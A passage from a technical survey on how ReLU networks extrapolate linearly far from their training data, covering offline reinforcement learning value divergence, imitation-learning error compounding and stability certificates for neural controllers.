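| Few | Yes | A number | Levels off at a value that depends on direction | Levels off soon after the data ends |
| Few | Yes | Class probabilities | Confidence levels off, possibly very near 100% | Little direct evidence |
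| Many | No | A number | Straight line in the end, perhaps with a small slope | Often drifts towards the mean training answer |
| Many | No | Class probabilities | Near certainty in the end | Often drifts towards the class frequencies |
| Many | Yes | A number | Levels off | Often drifts towards the mean training answer |
| Many | Yes | Class probabilities | Confidence levels off, possibly very near 100% | Often drifts towards the class frequencies |

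Layer normalisation has been most useful against diverging outputs in value learning, which the next section covers.

### Levelling off without reverting to the average

Several cases in more recent work resemble the drift but have other causes. TabPFN, the pretrained model for tables, does not continue upward trends beyond its data. Aguilar and colleagues also tested it in their experiment on x², with logarithms as features. They report that its outputs stay within the range of the training answers, which ends near 4, but its error of 85% implies an average output of about 6 or more, somewhat above that range. Either way, the outputs are well above the mean training answer of about 2.3. The model levels off near the edge of the data and does not return to the OCS.

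*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a stronger result for the family of models that includes TabPFN. These models use attention, which computes a weighted average over the training examples, with more weight on those that match the new input. If a new input matches all of them about equally, the average no longer depends on the input, so every such input receives the same prediction. The accuracy is then the share of test examples that belong to the predicted class. The proof assumes this equal matching, which the paper calls its most aggressive assumption and defends only for a single layer of attention. A very large input could instead produce very unequal weights.

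A drift towards small features can also cause a detector to miss unfamiliar images. A common detection method measures how far an image's features lie from the average training features, relative to the usual spread (the Mahalanobis distance). *Mahalanobis++* (2025) scaled down the features of unfamiliar images to test this method. The detector accepted all the images as familiar when their features were half the original size, and still did when the features were zero. Rescaling all features to the same length before measuring the distance improved detection.

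*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that AI models predicted record-breaking weather much less often than HRES, a leading physics-based model. This is because the AI models forecast the mean or median outcome given the current conditions. The OCS, by contrast, ignores those conditions. Suppose the conditions imply a temperature of 38 °C, with a standard deviation of 3 °C, in a place where the record is 40 °C and the yearly average is 15 °C. A model that forecasts the mean would predict 38 °C, so it would never predict a record in these conditions, although the chance of one is about 25%. A model that had reverted to the OCS would predict 15 °C.

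Which model looks better therefore depends on the score. Physics-based models usually do better when researchers examine only the extremes that occurred, and AI models usually do better when false alarms count heavily. *Beyond the record* (2026) instead tested AI systems that forecast probabilities for a range of outcomes. These systems outperformed leading physics-based systems for most variables and lead times, even beyond local historical records. But a record in one place may resemble conditions elsewhere in the training data, so these events are not necessarily far from that data in either sense.

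## Does linear extrapolation predict how learned value estimates fail?

A reinforcement learning agent often chooses the action with the highest value under a learned Q-function. This makes extrapolation errors more harmful, because it favours actions whose value is overestimated. The problem is worst in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try the actions it comes to prefer.

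### Learning from a fixed dataset

An offline dataset consists of recorded transitions. Each one contains a state s, the action a that some earlier controller took there, the reward r and the next state s′. Q-learning trains the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Using one estimate as the target for another is known as bootstrapping.

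The maximum runs over every action available in s′, including actions the dataset doesn't contain. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero, but the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how maximisation selects an optimistic error and bootstrapping then passes it on to other states. If the maximum adds an error b in every state and all rewards are zero, the estimates settle at a value B where B = γ(B + b). With γ = 0.99, B is 99b, although the true value is zero.

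Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* that an agent that can act in its environment corrects an overestimate by trying the action and getting a lower reward than it expected. Overestimation can even help such an agent explore. An offline agent can't try the action, so it never gets this correction.

### Where the preferred action lies

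With the state held fixed, the linear tail predicts which actions the agent will overestimate as they move away from the data. In robot control, each coordinate of an action (the force at one joint, say) usually has to lie between −1 and 1. The ray lemma alone is therefore not enough, because the last linear region might begin outside that range. The prediction depends on the stronger finding of Xu and colleagues that small networks become nearly linear soon after the data ends. If the Q-function there is close to c + g₁a₁ + ⋯ + gₙaₙ, it is highest when each coordinate is at a limit, 1 where gᵢ is positive and −1 where it is negative.

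For example, let the true value of a one-dimensional action be 1 − (a − 0.4)², which is highest at a = 0.4, and let the data cover actions from −0.5 to 0.3. At the right-hand edge, the value is 0.99 and rises with slope 0.2. A network that continues this slope predicts 1.13 at a = 1, so the agent prefers a = 1, where the true value is only 0.64. If the data had extended to 0.5, the slope at the edge would have been −0.2 and the agent would have chosen 0.4. Linear extrapolation therefore predicts this failure only if the Q-function is rising outward at the edge of the data in at least one direction.

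*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), which introduces the PARS algorithm, tests where the highest-valued actions lie. The researchers used four datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of offline data, mostly from simulated robots. They trained each Q-function with SARSA, which uses the next action in the dataset instead of the action with the highest estimated value, so maximisation could not inflate the estimates during training. They then trained a policy to maximise the finished Q-function and measured the length of its actions as a fraction of the maximum possible length.

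| Dataset | Actions in the data | Preferred actions | Preferred actions with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The share equals 1 only if every coordinate is at its limit, so the preferred actions lay near the corners of the permitted range in all four cases, as predicted.

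This confirms where the preferred actions lie, but not that the value estimates rise linearly. Any function that keeps rising up to the limit has its maximum there, whether or not it rises linearly. A network with layer normalisation must level off eventually, yet its preferred actions were almost the same. The measurements also don't show how bad these actions were, because full force is the best choice in some control problems and the table contains no true values to compare with the estimates.

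### Inside and outside the convex hull

The PARS study separates unseen actions into those inside and those outside the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the smallest action in the data to the largest. An unseen action inside the hull lies in a gap between recorded ones, and a network that fits the data on both sides has to pass from one known value to the other. Outside the hull, there is no data on the far side to keep a trend in the network's estimates from continuing.

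The study defines the hull separately for each state. When states are continuous, most occur only once in a dataset, so the hull would be a single action. The definition is then useful only if similar states are pooled or the state and action are treated together as one input.

Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, take the second course. They trained Q-functions for an agent that walks along a line from −10 to 10 and earns more reward the closer it is to the right-hand end. With several different datasets, the errors tended to be small inside the hull and just beyond it, and larger farther out. They also prove a bound in the NTK regime. If x is a new state-action pair, x′ the nearest pair in the data and d the distance between them, then

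|Q(x) − Q(x′)| ≤ C(√(md) + 2d),

where m is the smaller of the lengths of x and x′ and C is a constant.

The formula is the same inside and outside the hull. The hull matters only because it limits how large d can be. Suppose the data contain only the actions −0.8 and 0.8. The action 0 is inside the hull but 0.8 from the nearest data point, while 0.9 is outside the hull but only 0.1 from the nearest data point, so 0.9 has the tighter bound. The theorem limits how much the network's estimate changes between x′ and x. It doesn't limit the estimate's error, because the true value may change much faster.

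### The feedback loop between estimate and target

In the SARSA experiment, the Q-function was fully trained before anything maximised it. Ordinary Q-learning maximises the Q-function at every training step, which can make the estimates grow without limit. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) explain this growth as a feedback loop they call self-excitation.

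Take a single transition. Let x be the recorded state and action, and let x* be the next state together with the action the network currently prefers there. The error is

u = Q(x) − (r + γQ(x*)).

A gradient step with learning rate η changes Q(x) by −ηK(x, x)u, where K is the neural tangent kernel for the current weights. The step also changes Q(x*), by −ηK(x*, x)u. The new error is therefore

u × [1 + η(γK(x*, x) − K(x, x))].

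If γK(x*, x) is larger than K(x, x), the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it, so every step increases the error.

The simplest example is an estimate Q(a) = wa with one weight, for which K(a, a′) = aa′. Suppose the recorded action is 0.5, actions may go up to 1 and all rewards are zero. If w is positive, the action with the highest estimate is 1. With w = 1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate for the recorded action is 0.5 and its target is 0.99, so training increases w. An increase of 0.1 raises the estimate by 0.05 but the target by 0.099. The gap therefore widens with each update, and w grows without bound although the true value is zero. If the recorded action had been 1, the estimate would have been 1 and its target 0.99, so training would have decreased w. The estimate would have fallen by 0.1 for every 0.099 in the target, and the error would have shrunk.

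With many transitions, the errors form a vector and the number in round brackets becomes a matrix,

A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X),

where X contains all the recorded pairs, X* the corresponding next states with their preferred actions, and G the kernel values between them. The errors grow if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the Self-Excite Eigenvalue Measure (SEEM). If the preferred actions are close to the recorded ones, A is approximately −(1 − γ)G(X, X), which has no positive eigenvalues, so the loop requires the agent to depart from its data.

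In experiments on D4RL, the runs with higher discount factors had a positive SEEM, and their value estimates eventually exceeded a million. Within a run, SEEM and the estimates rose at the same time, which makes SEEM good for diagnosing divergence but is weaker evidence that it gives early warning. In one maze run, the raw SEEM stayed low while the estimates grew, and only a version computed from the normalised kernel showed the increase.

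### Forecasting the collapse

Yue and colleagues also predict how fast the estimates grow. They assume that after some point in training, the preferred actions stop changing and the kernel changes only in size. They observed this in all their D4RL environments but could not explain it.

The growth law then follows from how a ReLU network scales. If the biases are negligible, multiplying all the weights of an L-layer network by p multiplies its output by p^L and its kernel by p^(2L−2). In a two-layer network, output and kernel both grow like p², so the kernel is proportional to the output. The error grows at a rate proportional to the kernel times the error, which gives

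du/dt = cu², and therefore 1/u = 1/u₀ − ct.

The reciprocal of the error falls in a straight line and reaches zero at a finite time, when the error itself becomes infinite.

They tested this on a toy task in which an agent moves around a plane with eight possible actions and never receives any reward, so every true value is zero. The dataset had 100 state-action pairs, and the network had two layers and 200 hidden units. From steps 450 to 500 they fitted the line

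1/‖u‖ ≈ 0.87 − 0.00144t,

where ‖u‖ is the length of the error vector. It reaches zero at about step 605. When training continued, the network's outputs and weights ceased to be valid numbers at that step. The error had been only about 7 at step 500.

This forecast is impressive, but the theory gave only the shape of the curve, whose slope and position came from the 50 observed steps. It also predicts the timing of a failure that had already begun, in a task with no continuous range of actions along which to extrapolate.

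The D4RL experiments used Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its size. Once the gradients keep pointing the same way, every weight changes by about the same amount at each step, so the weights grow in proportion to the number of steps, t, and the output of an L-layer network grows in proportion to t^L. The networks in these experiments had three layers, and their value estimates grew roughly as t^3.

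These experiments left out two common safeguards. One is a penalty that keeps the policy close to the data. The other is a target network, a slowly changing copy of the Q-function that supplies the targets. The growth laws therefore describe how the loop behaves without these safeguards.

### What the kernel explains and what the linear tail explains

The error equation and SEEM depend on the kernel and would hold for any smooth enough network, however it behaves far from the data. They don't require infinite width, because the kernel is recalculated from the current weights. The growth laws also assume that the kernel settles into a fixed shape, and they rely on how a ReLU network's output scales with its weights. This scaling is a different property from linearity along a ray, which describes how the output changes with the input.

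Yue and colleagues use linear tails to explain why SEEM becomes positive. They prove that, for a two-layer ReLU network, K(x, tx) grows in proportion to t. A small change in a line's slope changes its value more farther out. In a network with two inputs and 10,000 hidden units, training on the point (0.1, 0.2) changed the output at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as at the training point, by their normalised measure. Linear tails also make the preferred actions likely to be extreme, and they found that preferred actions did move to the limits when the estimates diverged.

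The loop can diverge even though actions are bounded. With one transition and γ = 0.99, it diverges if K(x*, x) exceeds K(x, x) by about 1%. A modest upward slope between the data and the edge of the permitted action range can produce that difference. The geometry is therefore a plausible cause of the divergence, but the evidence for exact linearity at these short distances is still indirect.

### Layer normalisation in the critic

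If the kernel grows with distance, bounding it should weaken the loop. Yue and colleagues show that with layer normalisation, K(x, x + tv) stays below a constant for every distance t. The constant depends on the weights, since multiplying the outgoing weights by 10 multiplies part of the kernel by 100. A bounded kernel can still exceed K(x, x) by the necessary 1%, so the bound doesn't prove that training converges. Yue and colleagues present the argument as an intuitive explanation.

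On a walking task, layer normalisation kept SEEM low and the estimates stable, while dropout and weight decay hardly helped. It helped most when data were scarce. Yue and colleagues kept only 1% of the transitions from nine robot datasets and added layer normalisation to the critic, the network that estimates the Q-function. The total score of CQL, which lowers the estimates of unseen actions, rose from about 50 to 300. That of TD3+BC, which penalises the policy for departing from the recorded actions, rose from about 70 to 228. With all the data, layer normalisation barely changed the scores.

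They also ran tests on six maze datasets where a method called Diffusion Q-learning often diverged. Its average score over the last ten checkpoints was 29.6 without layer normalisation, 73.1 with it, and 80.8 when training also favoured transitions from successful runs. They set the reward for success to 10 in these tests, which may account for some of the gain.

One normalisation layer anywhere in the network is enough to bound the outputs, but its position still affected the score. On one large maze, normalising only the first hidden layer scored 0, normalising only the last scored 17.8, and normalising all three scored 72.7. On another large maze, each of these choices scored at least 60.

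### A bounded estimate can still choose the wrong action

Layer normalisation limits the size of the value estimates, but the agent's choice depends only on their order. Suppose the network correctly estimates a recorded action at 10, but estimates an extreme action at 12 when it is worth only 2. Both estimates are well below a bound of 50 and neither diverges, but the agent still chooses the worse action every time. This fits the PARS measurements, in which layer normalisation left the preferred actions at the limits of the action range.

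Gulcehre and colleagues address the order directly. They do not maximise during training and let the agent take the highest-rated action only once it is in use. Even that single step relies on extrapolated estimates, so they add a penalty during training,

Σ max(Q(s, aᵢ) − Q(s, a) + ν, 0)²,

where a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all the others and ν is a margin. The penalty is zero only if the recorded action beats every alternative by at least ν. Applied to all the data equally, it would favour common actions over good ones, so they give more weight to transitions from states that led to high rewards. They report better results than other offline methods on a set of Atari games. The sum requires a list of possible actions, which continuous control does not provide.

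PARS applies the same idea to continuous actions. Because a network cannot learn from the data what the true trend is beyond them, PARS requires only that estimates outside the hull stay below the best estimate inside it. This rule is cautious, but it can be wrong about the true values. In the paper's own toy example, the target is a constant times the distance from the origin, and the data lie within a radius of 0.5. The paper describes the rising estimates outside that circle as catastrophic overestimation, but the target's formula also rises there, in a straight line along every ray. The rule would therefore forbid estimates that rise as the formula does.

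### Scaling rewards and penalising impossible actions

PARS uses two methods to keep the outside estimates low. One multiplies all rewards by a large constant, between 100 and 10,000 in the mazes, in a network with layer normalisation. A network's outputs start near zero and rise during training towards positive targets. With larger targets, small differences between inputs produce larger differences in output, so the network has to learn finer distinctions. The kernel between recorded and outside actions then shrinks relative to the kernel among recorded actions, and the outside estimates rise less. In three maze datasets, multiplying rewards by 100 reduced the share of inactive units from over 90% to between 54% and 58%, which is consistent with the network using more of its capacity.

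This works only if the true values are positive. If they are negative, estimates that stay near zero make the unseen actions look best, so the paper recommends shifting the rewards.

The other device trains the Q-function to output the lowest possible value for actions the robot cannot perform, 100 to 1,000 times beyond the permitted range. If the Q-function is straight between the data and these actions, it must slope downwards from the data to reach that low value. A line from 10 at a = 0.5 to 0 at a = 1,000 falls by only about 0.005 before a = 1, but this is enough to rank the recorded action higher. However, the function may not be straight, and it could rise just outside the data before falling. Placing the penalties closer leaves less room for such a rise, but it disturbed the estimates for possible actions and lowered performance.

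PARS averaged 81.6 on eight maze datasets, compared with 60.6 for the best earlier methods. On the two largest mazes it scored 66.4 and 51.4, where no earlier general method exceeded 22.4. The improvement was much smaller on robot-hand tasks (79.9 against 75.0) and on walking and hopping tasks (77.3 against 76.3). The researchers tuned PARS for each dataset and used four to ten critics. With a single setting for all the mazes, it still averaged 78.2.

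A further experiment uses implicit Q-learning (IQL) to help separate the causes. IQL evaluates only recorded actions during training, so if the penalty works by correcting extrapolation, it should make little difference to IQL.

| Maze dataset | IQL | With reward scaling and layer normalisation | With the penalty as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 66.5 | 83.0 | 81.1 |
| Large | 45.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
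| Very large | 13.3 | 36.6 | 37.3 |

The penalty made almost no difference, but reward scaling with layer normalisation helped a great deal, even though there were no unseen actions to suppress. At least part of that benefit must come from better estimates for the recorded actions, so the high scores of PARS do not by themselves measure how much damage linear extrapolation does.

### Staying near the data

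*SMAC* (2026) sorts most offline methods by whether they keep the policy close to the data, restrict which actions enter the target, or lower the estimates of unseen actions. DOGE, by Li and colleagues, keeps the policy close but is meant to let it use the gaps inside the hull. It trains a second network to predict the distance between a randomly drawn action and the recorded action for a given state, so the best prediction is the average distance to the recorded actions. DOGE then looks for the policy with the highest estimated value among those whose average distance is no greater than that of the data.

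If half the recorded actions in a state are −1 and half are 1, the average distance is 1 everywhere between them, so DOGE permits the whole interval. If 90% are −1 and 10% are 1, the average distance at a is 1 + 0.8a and the limit is 0.36. For that state taken alone, DOGE allows only actions up to −0.8. It excludes the rare action 1, although that action is in the data and might be the best one. The constraint therefore follows the centre of the data more closely than the hull.

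DOGE's total score on twelve walking and hopping datasets was 769, compared with 726 for CQL. On six mazes it scored 403, compared with 389 for IQL, a difference well within the variation between runs. A more specific test removed the data from two small areas on the route to the goal. TD3+BC, CQL and IQL all lost much of their performance, while DOGE remained competitive. This supports the claim that Q-functions can be useful in small gaps in the data, and that forbidding all unseen actions loses some performance.

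Yao, Lei and colleagues (*Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood*, 2025) change the Q-function instead of the policy. Their method, SQOG, adds noise to each recorded action and trains the value estimate for the altered action towards the estimate for the original. This corrects nearby estimates that are too high or too low. It should also flatten the slope at the edge of the data, the slope that a linear tail would continue, although they did not measure the tail.

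SQOG averaged 70.7 on the twelve walking and hopping datasets, compared with 64.1 for DOGE and 58.2 for TD3+BC. In a pendulum task with a one-dimensional action, its estimates for unseen actions were closer to the true values than TD3+BC's. One of its theoretical guarantees is weak. It establishes only that the Q-function is uniformly continuous on and near the hull, which is true of every continuous function on a closed, bounded region, however steep the function is. Yao and colleagues apply their method only near the data and describe the values of faraway actions as an open challenge.

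### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Another approach subtracts a penalty from each estimate, and the penalty is large where the data are sparse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general form as Q̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a), where Γ is the penalty. If the estimate rises linearly away from the data, by 0.5 per unit of distance, Γ has to rise faster than that, or the agent will still prefer the most extreme action.

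Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute the penalty from the disagreement between two Q-functions. They average the two estimates and subtract half the difference, which with their settings gives the lower estimate. They then move the agent's action a short way in the direction that raises this lower bound, and use the adjusted action in training. They report that this improved both TD3+BC and Diffusion Q-learning on D4RL.

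However, two networks trained on the same data can both trend upward. If one estimate rises by 0.5 per unit of distance and the other by 0.3, their disagreement grows with distance, but even the lower estimate keeps rising. Disagreement therefore protects the agent only if it grows faster than the average estimate. The Bayesian classifiers of Kristiadi and colleagues had a similar limitation.

### Learned reward models

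The argument about maximisation also applies to systems that learn a reward model from human judgements and then train a policy to score highly on it, because this training will tend to find outputs that the model overrates. Two other parts of the account need not apply. A fixed reward model does not use its own estimates as targets, so it has no loop of the kind SEEM measures. If it scores text, its inputs are sequences of words, so there is no straight line to follow to a corner of a permitted range. Overrated outputs in such a model would therefore be evidence of selection for errors, but not of a linear tail.

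## What does the geometry predict about a policy whose actions change its later inputs?

Unlike a classifier's answer, a policy's action helps determine the next input. A small mistake can therefore carry an agent away from its training data and onto the policy's linear tail. Whether the agent comes back depends on both the tail and the environment.

### The action far from the data

Beyond the last bend on a ray of states, each output of a ReLU policy has the form st + c, where t is the position along the ray and s and c are constants. The agent's behaviour there depends on how the designer turns these outputs into an action.

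If the outputs are logits for a list of actions, the softmax almost always settles on one action, just as it settles on one class in a classifier. Suppose a vehicle's logits are 0.2t + 3 for braking and 0.5t for accelerating. The vehicle brakes with a probability of 82% at t = 5 and 50% at t = 10. At t = 40, it accelerates with a probability of 99.99%. An agent still learning would explore very little there, since it would try the brake only about once in 8,000 decisions.

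If the output is itself the action, such as a force or a voltage, the action grows linearly without limit. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* gives the example of a robot arm that receives extreme voltages because its camera image is brighter than any in training.

Most machines have limits, so designers clip the output to a fixed range or squash it with a function such as tanh. Every action coordinate with a non-zero tail slope then ends up at a limit, the upper one if the slope is positive and the lower one if it is negative. In *Learning the optimal state-feedback via supervised imitation learning*, Tailor and Izzo (2019) trained networks with ReLU hidden layers and a tanh output to fly a simulated quadcopter whose thrust could range from 0 to 9.1 newtons. Far along almost any ray, such a network must output either full thrust or none. The same holds for the smoother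 softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), which they introduced as an alternative to ReLU, because the two functions never differ by more than about 0.69.

Here the extreme actions come from the policy's own output, not from maximising a value estimate as in the previous section, so they would occur even in a policy that had never used a Q-function. They are not always mistakes, since the optimal thrust was either full or zero when Tailor and Izzo optimised for the fastest possible flight.

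There are exceptions. As in a classifier, a tie for the largest tail slope prevents certainty, so logits of 0.5t and 0.5t + 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73% at every distance t. A continuous action with a tail slope of zero stays constant, possibly well inside its limits, and layer normalisation makes the output level off. Many agents also normalise their observations by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the mean and standard deviation stay fixed after training, this step is just another affine layer and the tail remains. Clipping the normalised observations removes the tail because it bounds the network's input.

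Other types of policy may behave differently. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, 2025) studied robot policies that produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. When shown pictures of cats and dogs, such a policy still output an action sequence from its training data. The paper hypothesizes that these policies work like a lookup table, finding the closest training image and recalling its actions.

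### Closing the loop

The following example is constructed to show how a tail interacts with an environment. The state is a single number s, the agent wants to keep it at zero, and each action u changes it according to

next s = 1.2s + u.

Without action, the state grows by 20% per step. Suppose the policy has learned u = −0.7s near zero. The next state is then 0.5s, so any small deviation halves at every step.

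If actions are clipped to between −1 and 1, then for s above about 1.43 the action is −1 and the next state is 1.2s − 1. This is smaller than s only if s is below 5. From s = 4, the state moves to 3.8, 3.56 and 3.27 and converges to zero. From s = 6, it moves to 6.2, 6.44 and 6.73 and grows without bound.

Suppose instead that the actions have no limit, but the policy bends at s = 2 and continues as u = −1.2 − 0.1s. The next state is then 1.1s − 1.2, and the threshold moves from 5 to 12. A third policy, u = −0.7s everywhere, is identical to the other two near zero but returns the state toward zero from any distance.

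The environment matters as much. The table shows the largest deviation from which the state returns when the growth factor is reduced from 1.2, assuming that each policy treats negative states as the mirror image of positive ones.

| Policy away from zero | Growth factor 0.9 | Growth factor 1.05 | Growth factor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped at size 1 | Any | 20 | 5 |
| Continues as −1.2 − 0.1s | Any | Any | 12 |
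| Continues as −0.7s | Any | Any | Any |

In general, if the tail is u = a + ks and the growth factor is g, the next state is (g + k)s + a. Far from zero, the state shrinks if g + k is between −1 and 1 and keeps moving away from zero if it is above 1. If it is below −1, the policy overcorrects and the state swings from side to side by growing amounts. The tail slope k comes from the network and g comes from the environment, so predicting the outcome requires both.

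The example also shows why an extreme action is weak evidence of a bad policy. With clipped actions and a growth factor of 1.2, −1 is the best available action for any large s, and no policy could bring the state back from beyond 5. You also can't tell from the action which side of this threshold the agent is on, because the policy outputs −1 at both 4.99 and 5.01. A state that starts at 5.01 takes about 25 steps to move one unit away from the threshold.

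### When the state changes direction

With several state variables, an agent that leaves its training data may not move along a single ray. Each step can turn the state in a new direction, where the policy has a different tail slope, so checking each direction separately can give the wrong answer.

In another constructed example, the state has two variables and actions can move both freely. Near the horizontal axis, the policy and the environment together move (x₁, x₂) to (−0.2x₂, 2x₁). Near the vertical axis, they move it to (−2x₂, 0.2x₁). Each rule is stable on its own, since applying it twice multiplies the state by −0.4. But from (1, 0) the first rule leads to (0, 2), where the second rule applies and leads to (−4, 0). The state then moves to (0, −8) and (16, 0), doubling its distance from the origin at every step. A ReLU policy can produce this behaviour if it switches between the rules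 in narrow cones around the diagonals, which this path never enters.

The bias-free network still approximates the policy's output far from the origin in every direction. Predicting whether the agent returns requires combining that network with a model of the environment and following the state from cone to cone.

### Certified regions

Control engineers can do this within a limited region. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which a system returns to its target. To show that a state belongs to it, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. In the clipped example with a growth factor of 1.2, s² meets these conditions while s is between −5 and 5. One step from s = 4 reduces s² from 16 to 14.4, but one step from s = 6 increases it from 36 to 38.4.

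*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) finds ellipsoids that lie entirely inside the region of attraction when the environment is linear. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) considers piecewise-affine environments. With a ReLU policy, the whole loop is then piecewise affine, which makes the search for a Lyapunov function more tractable. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) instead compares the network with a trusted controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. If the largest difference between their outputs over a given set of states is small enough, the loop is stable. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still give a stable loop.

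These guarantees all apply only within a bounded set of states that the user chooses or the method computes. The more recent *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) constructs ReLU controllers together with their certificates, which have the same restriction. The restriction is partly unavoidable, because if a linear environment is unstable and actions are limited, the region of attraction must have a boundary, as it does at 5 in the example. A certificate covers every state in the certified region, however far that state is from the training data, but guarantees nothing about states outside the region.

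### How small errors carry an agent off its data

An agent can reach its policy's tail from an ordinary starting point. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the expert in the constructed example always starts at s = 0 and stays there. The recordings then contain no corrections, and a policy that always outputs zero fits them perfectly. Under this policy, with a growth factor of 1.2, a disturbance of 0.001 grows to about 9 within 50 steps.

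*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can also grow exponentially in an environment that is stable by itself. The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own expert. Each expert's behaviour is stable in its own environment but unstable in the other, and the recordings are not enough to tell reliably which environment they came from. An imitator that copies the recordings closely will therefore be unstable in one of the two environments.

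In a simulation of such an environment, ordinary imitation accumulated large errors. Doing nothing gave larger errors at first but smaller errors than every learned policy in the long run. The theorem assumes a smooth policy, so it does not formally cover ReLU networks, which have kinks at their region boundaries. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the environment may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings of the expert can rule out exponential growth in error, whatever kind of policy it uses.

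As with direction coverage, the remedy is broader data. Simple imitation works if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that adding random noise to the expert's actions during some of the recordings is enough. The noise pushes the system off its path, and the recordings then show how the expert recovers. Unlike in earlier methods, the expert does not have to watch the learner and correct its mistakes.

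They also analyse action chunking, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state in between. This helps if the environment is stable by itself. Over ten steps without feedback, a deviation shrinks to 35% of its size if the growth factor is 0.9, but grows sixfold if the factor is 1.2.

Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann (2025), in *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control*, trained a network to control real hardware, keeping a plate hovering over magnetic coils by imitating a commercial controller. Standard imitation failed because the errors compounded. The network succeeded after the team repeatedly pushed the plate's target position off course in the training data and recorded the recovery. The network was recurrent and lacked the piecewise-linear structure of a ReLU network, so the result supports the account of compounding errors but does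 not test the linear tail.

Another option is to keep learning during use. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) recommends this for controllers trained on recorded data, because their actions change the distribution of states they encounter.

### How finely policies divide the states they visit

A policy could in principle handle its usual states with many small linear regions and leave everything else to a few large ones. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether training produces this pattern. They trained ReLU policies with 32 to 192 hidden units on four simulated walking and swimming tasks. They then joined the successive states of an episode with straight segments and counted how often this path crossed from one region to another. Their measure of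 density is

crossings / (number of units × length of the path).

For example, a 64-unit policy whose path has length 50 and crosses 640 boundaries has a density of 0.2.

The researchers expected the density of linear regions to rise where the policy spends its time, since smaller regions allow finer control. Along a fixed path taken from the fully trained policy, the density rose by only about 50% during training. Along the paths the policy took at each stage of training, it fell, because path length grew faster than the number of boundary crossings. Paths made by random actions had densities in the same range as those of the trained policy.

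New networks trained to imitate the finished policies earned similar rewards with a much lower density of linear regions, and that density did not rise during training. Different starting weights may explain part of the difference in density, but good control in these tasks evidently did not require especially small regions. Training seems to improve a policy mainly by adjusting the affine maps it already has.

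The part of the state space that a policy was trained on is not divided much more finely than the rest. Cohan and colleagues counted the boundaries along random lines through the origin and found that the number hardly changed during training. They did not report where the outermost boundary lay, so the counts do not show how far out the linear tail begins.

### Controllers outside their training range

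Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct test in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, where they trained controllers from a few starting states and tested them from others. Their theory covers a linear environment and a linear policy u = Kx, with K = 0 at the start of training. If the starting states do not cover every direction, infinitely many matrices K minimise the training objective. Each training step changes K only along the directions of states visited during training, so the trained controller outputs zero for any state perpendicular to all of them.

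Whether the controller extrapolates then depends on where the environment takes it. In one of their examples, a state that starts on one axis stays there, so the controller learns nothing about the other axes. In another, the environment moves the state from each axis to the next, so a single starting state leads through all of them. For D state variables and episodes of H steps, the remaining error in the untrained directions is at most

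4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

of the error of a controller that does nothing there. With D = 5, this limit is 64% for H = 5 and 2.6% for H = 45.

They then trained ReLU networks to balance a pendulum and to steer a simulated quadcopter. Both controllers reached their targets almost perfectly from lower starting positions than any in training. The researchers also constructed controllers that did well from the training positions and badly from the new ones, so good training performance did not guarantee this result. But the networks' outputs were close to zero early in training, so the pendulum and the quadcopter fell, and training therefore included some states similar to the new starting positions. The experiment supports the importance of the states visited in training more than it tests how the networks behave far off-distribution.

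The spacecraft and quadcopter controllers in *Real-time optimal control via Deep Neural Networks* (2016) are a harder test, because they learned from recorded optimal trajectories. They could still reach the target from outside the training area, even from below the landing point, where the craft had to move upwards, which it had not done in training. If thrust increases as the craft gets lower, extending that trend in a straight line gives more thrust below the landing point, as the craft needs to climb. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) reports that a controller also succeeded from outside its intended set of starting states, where an optimisation-based controller found no suitable action. These starting points were all fairly close to the training range, so the results do not show what happens farther out.

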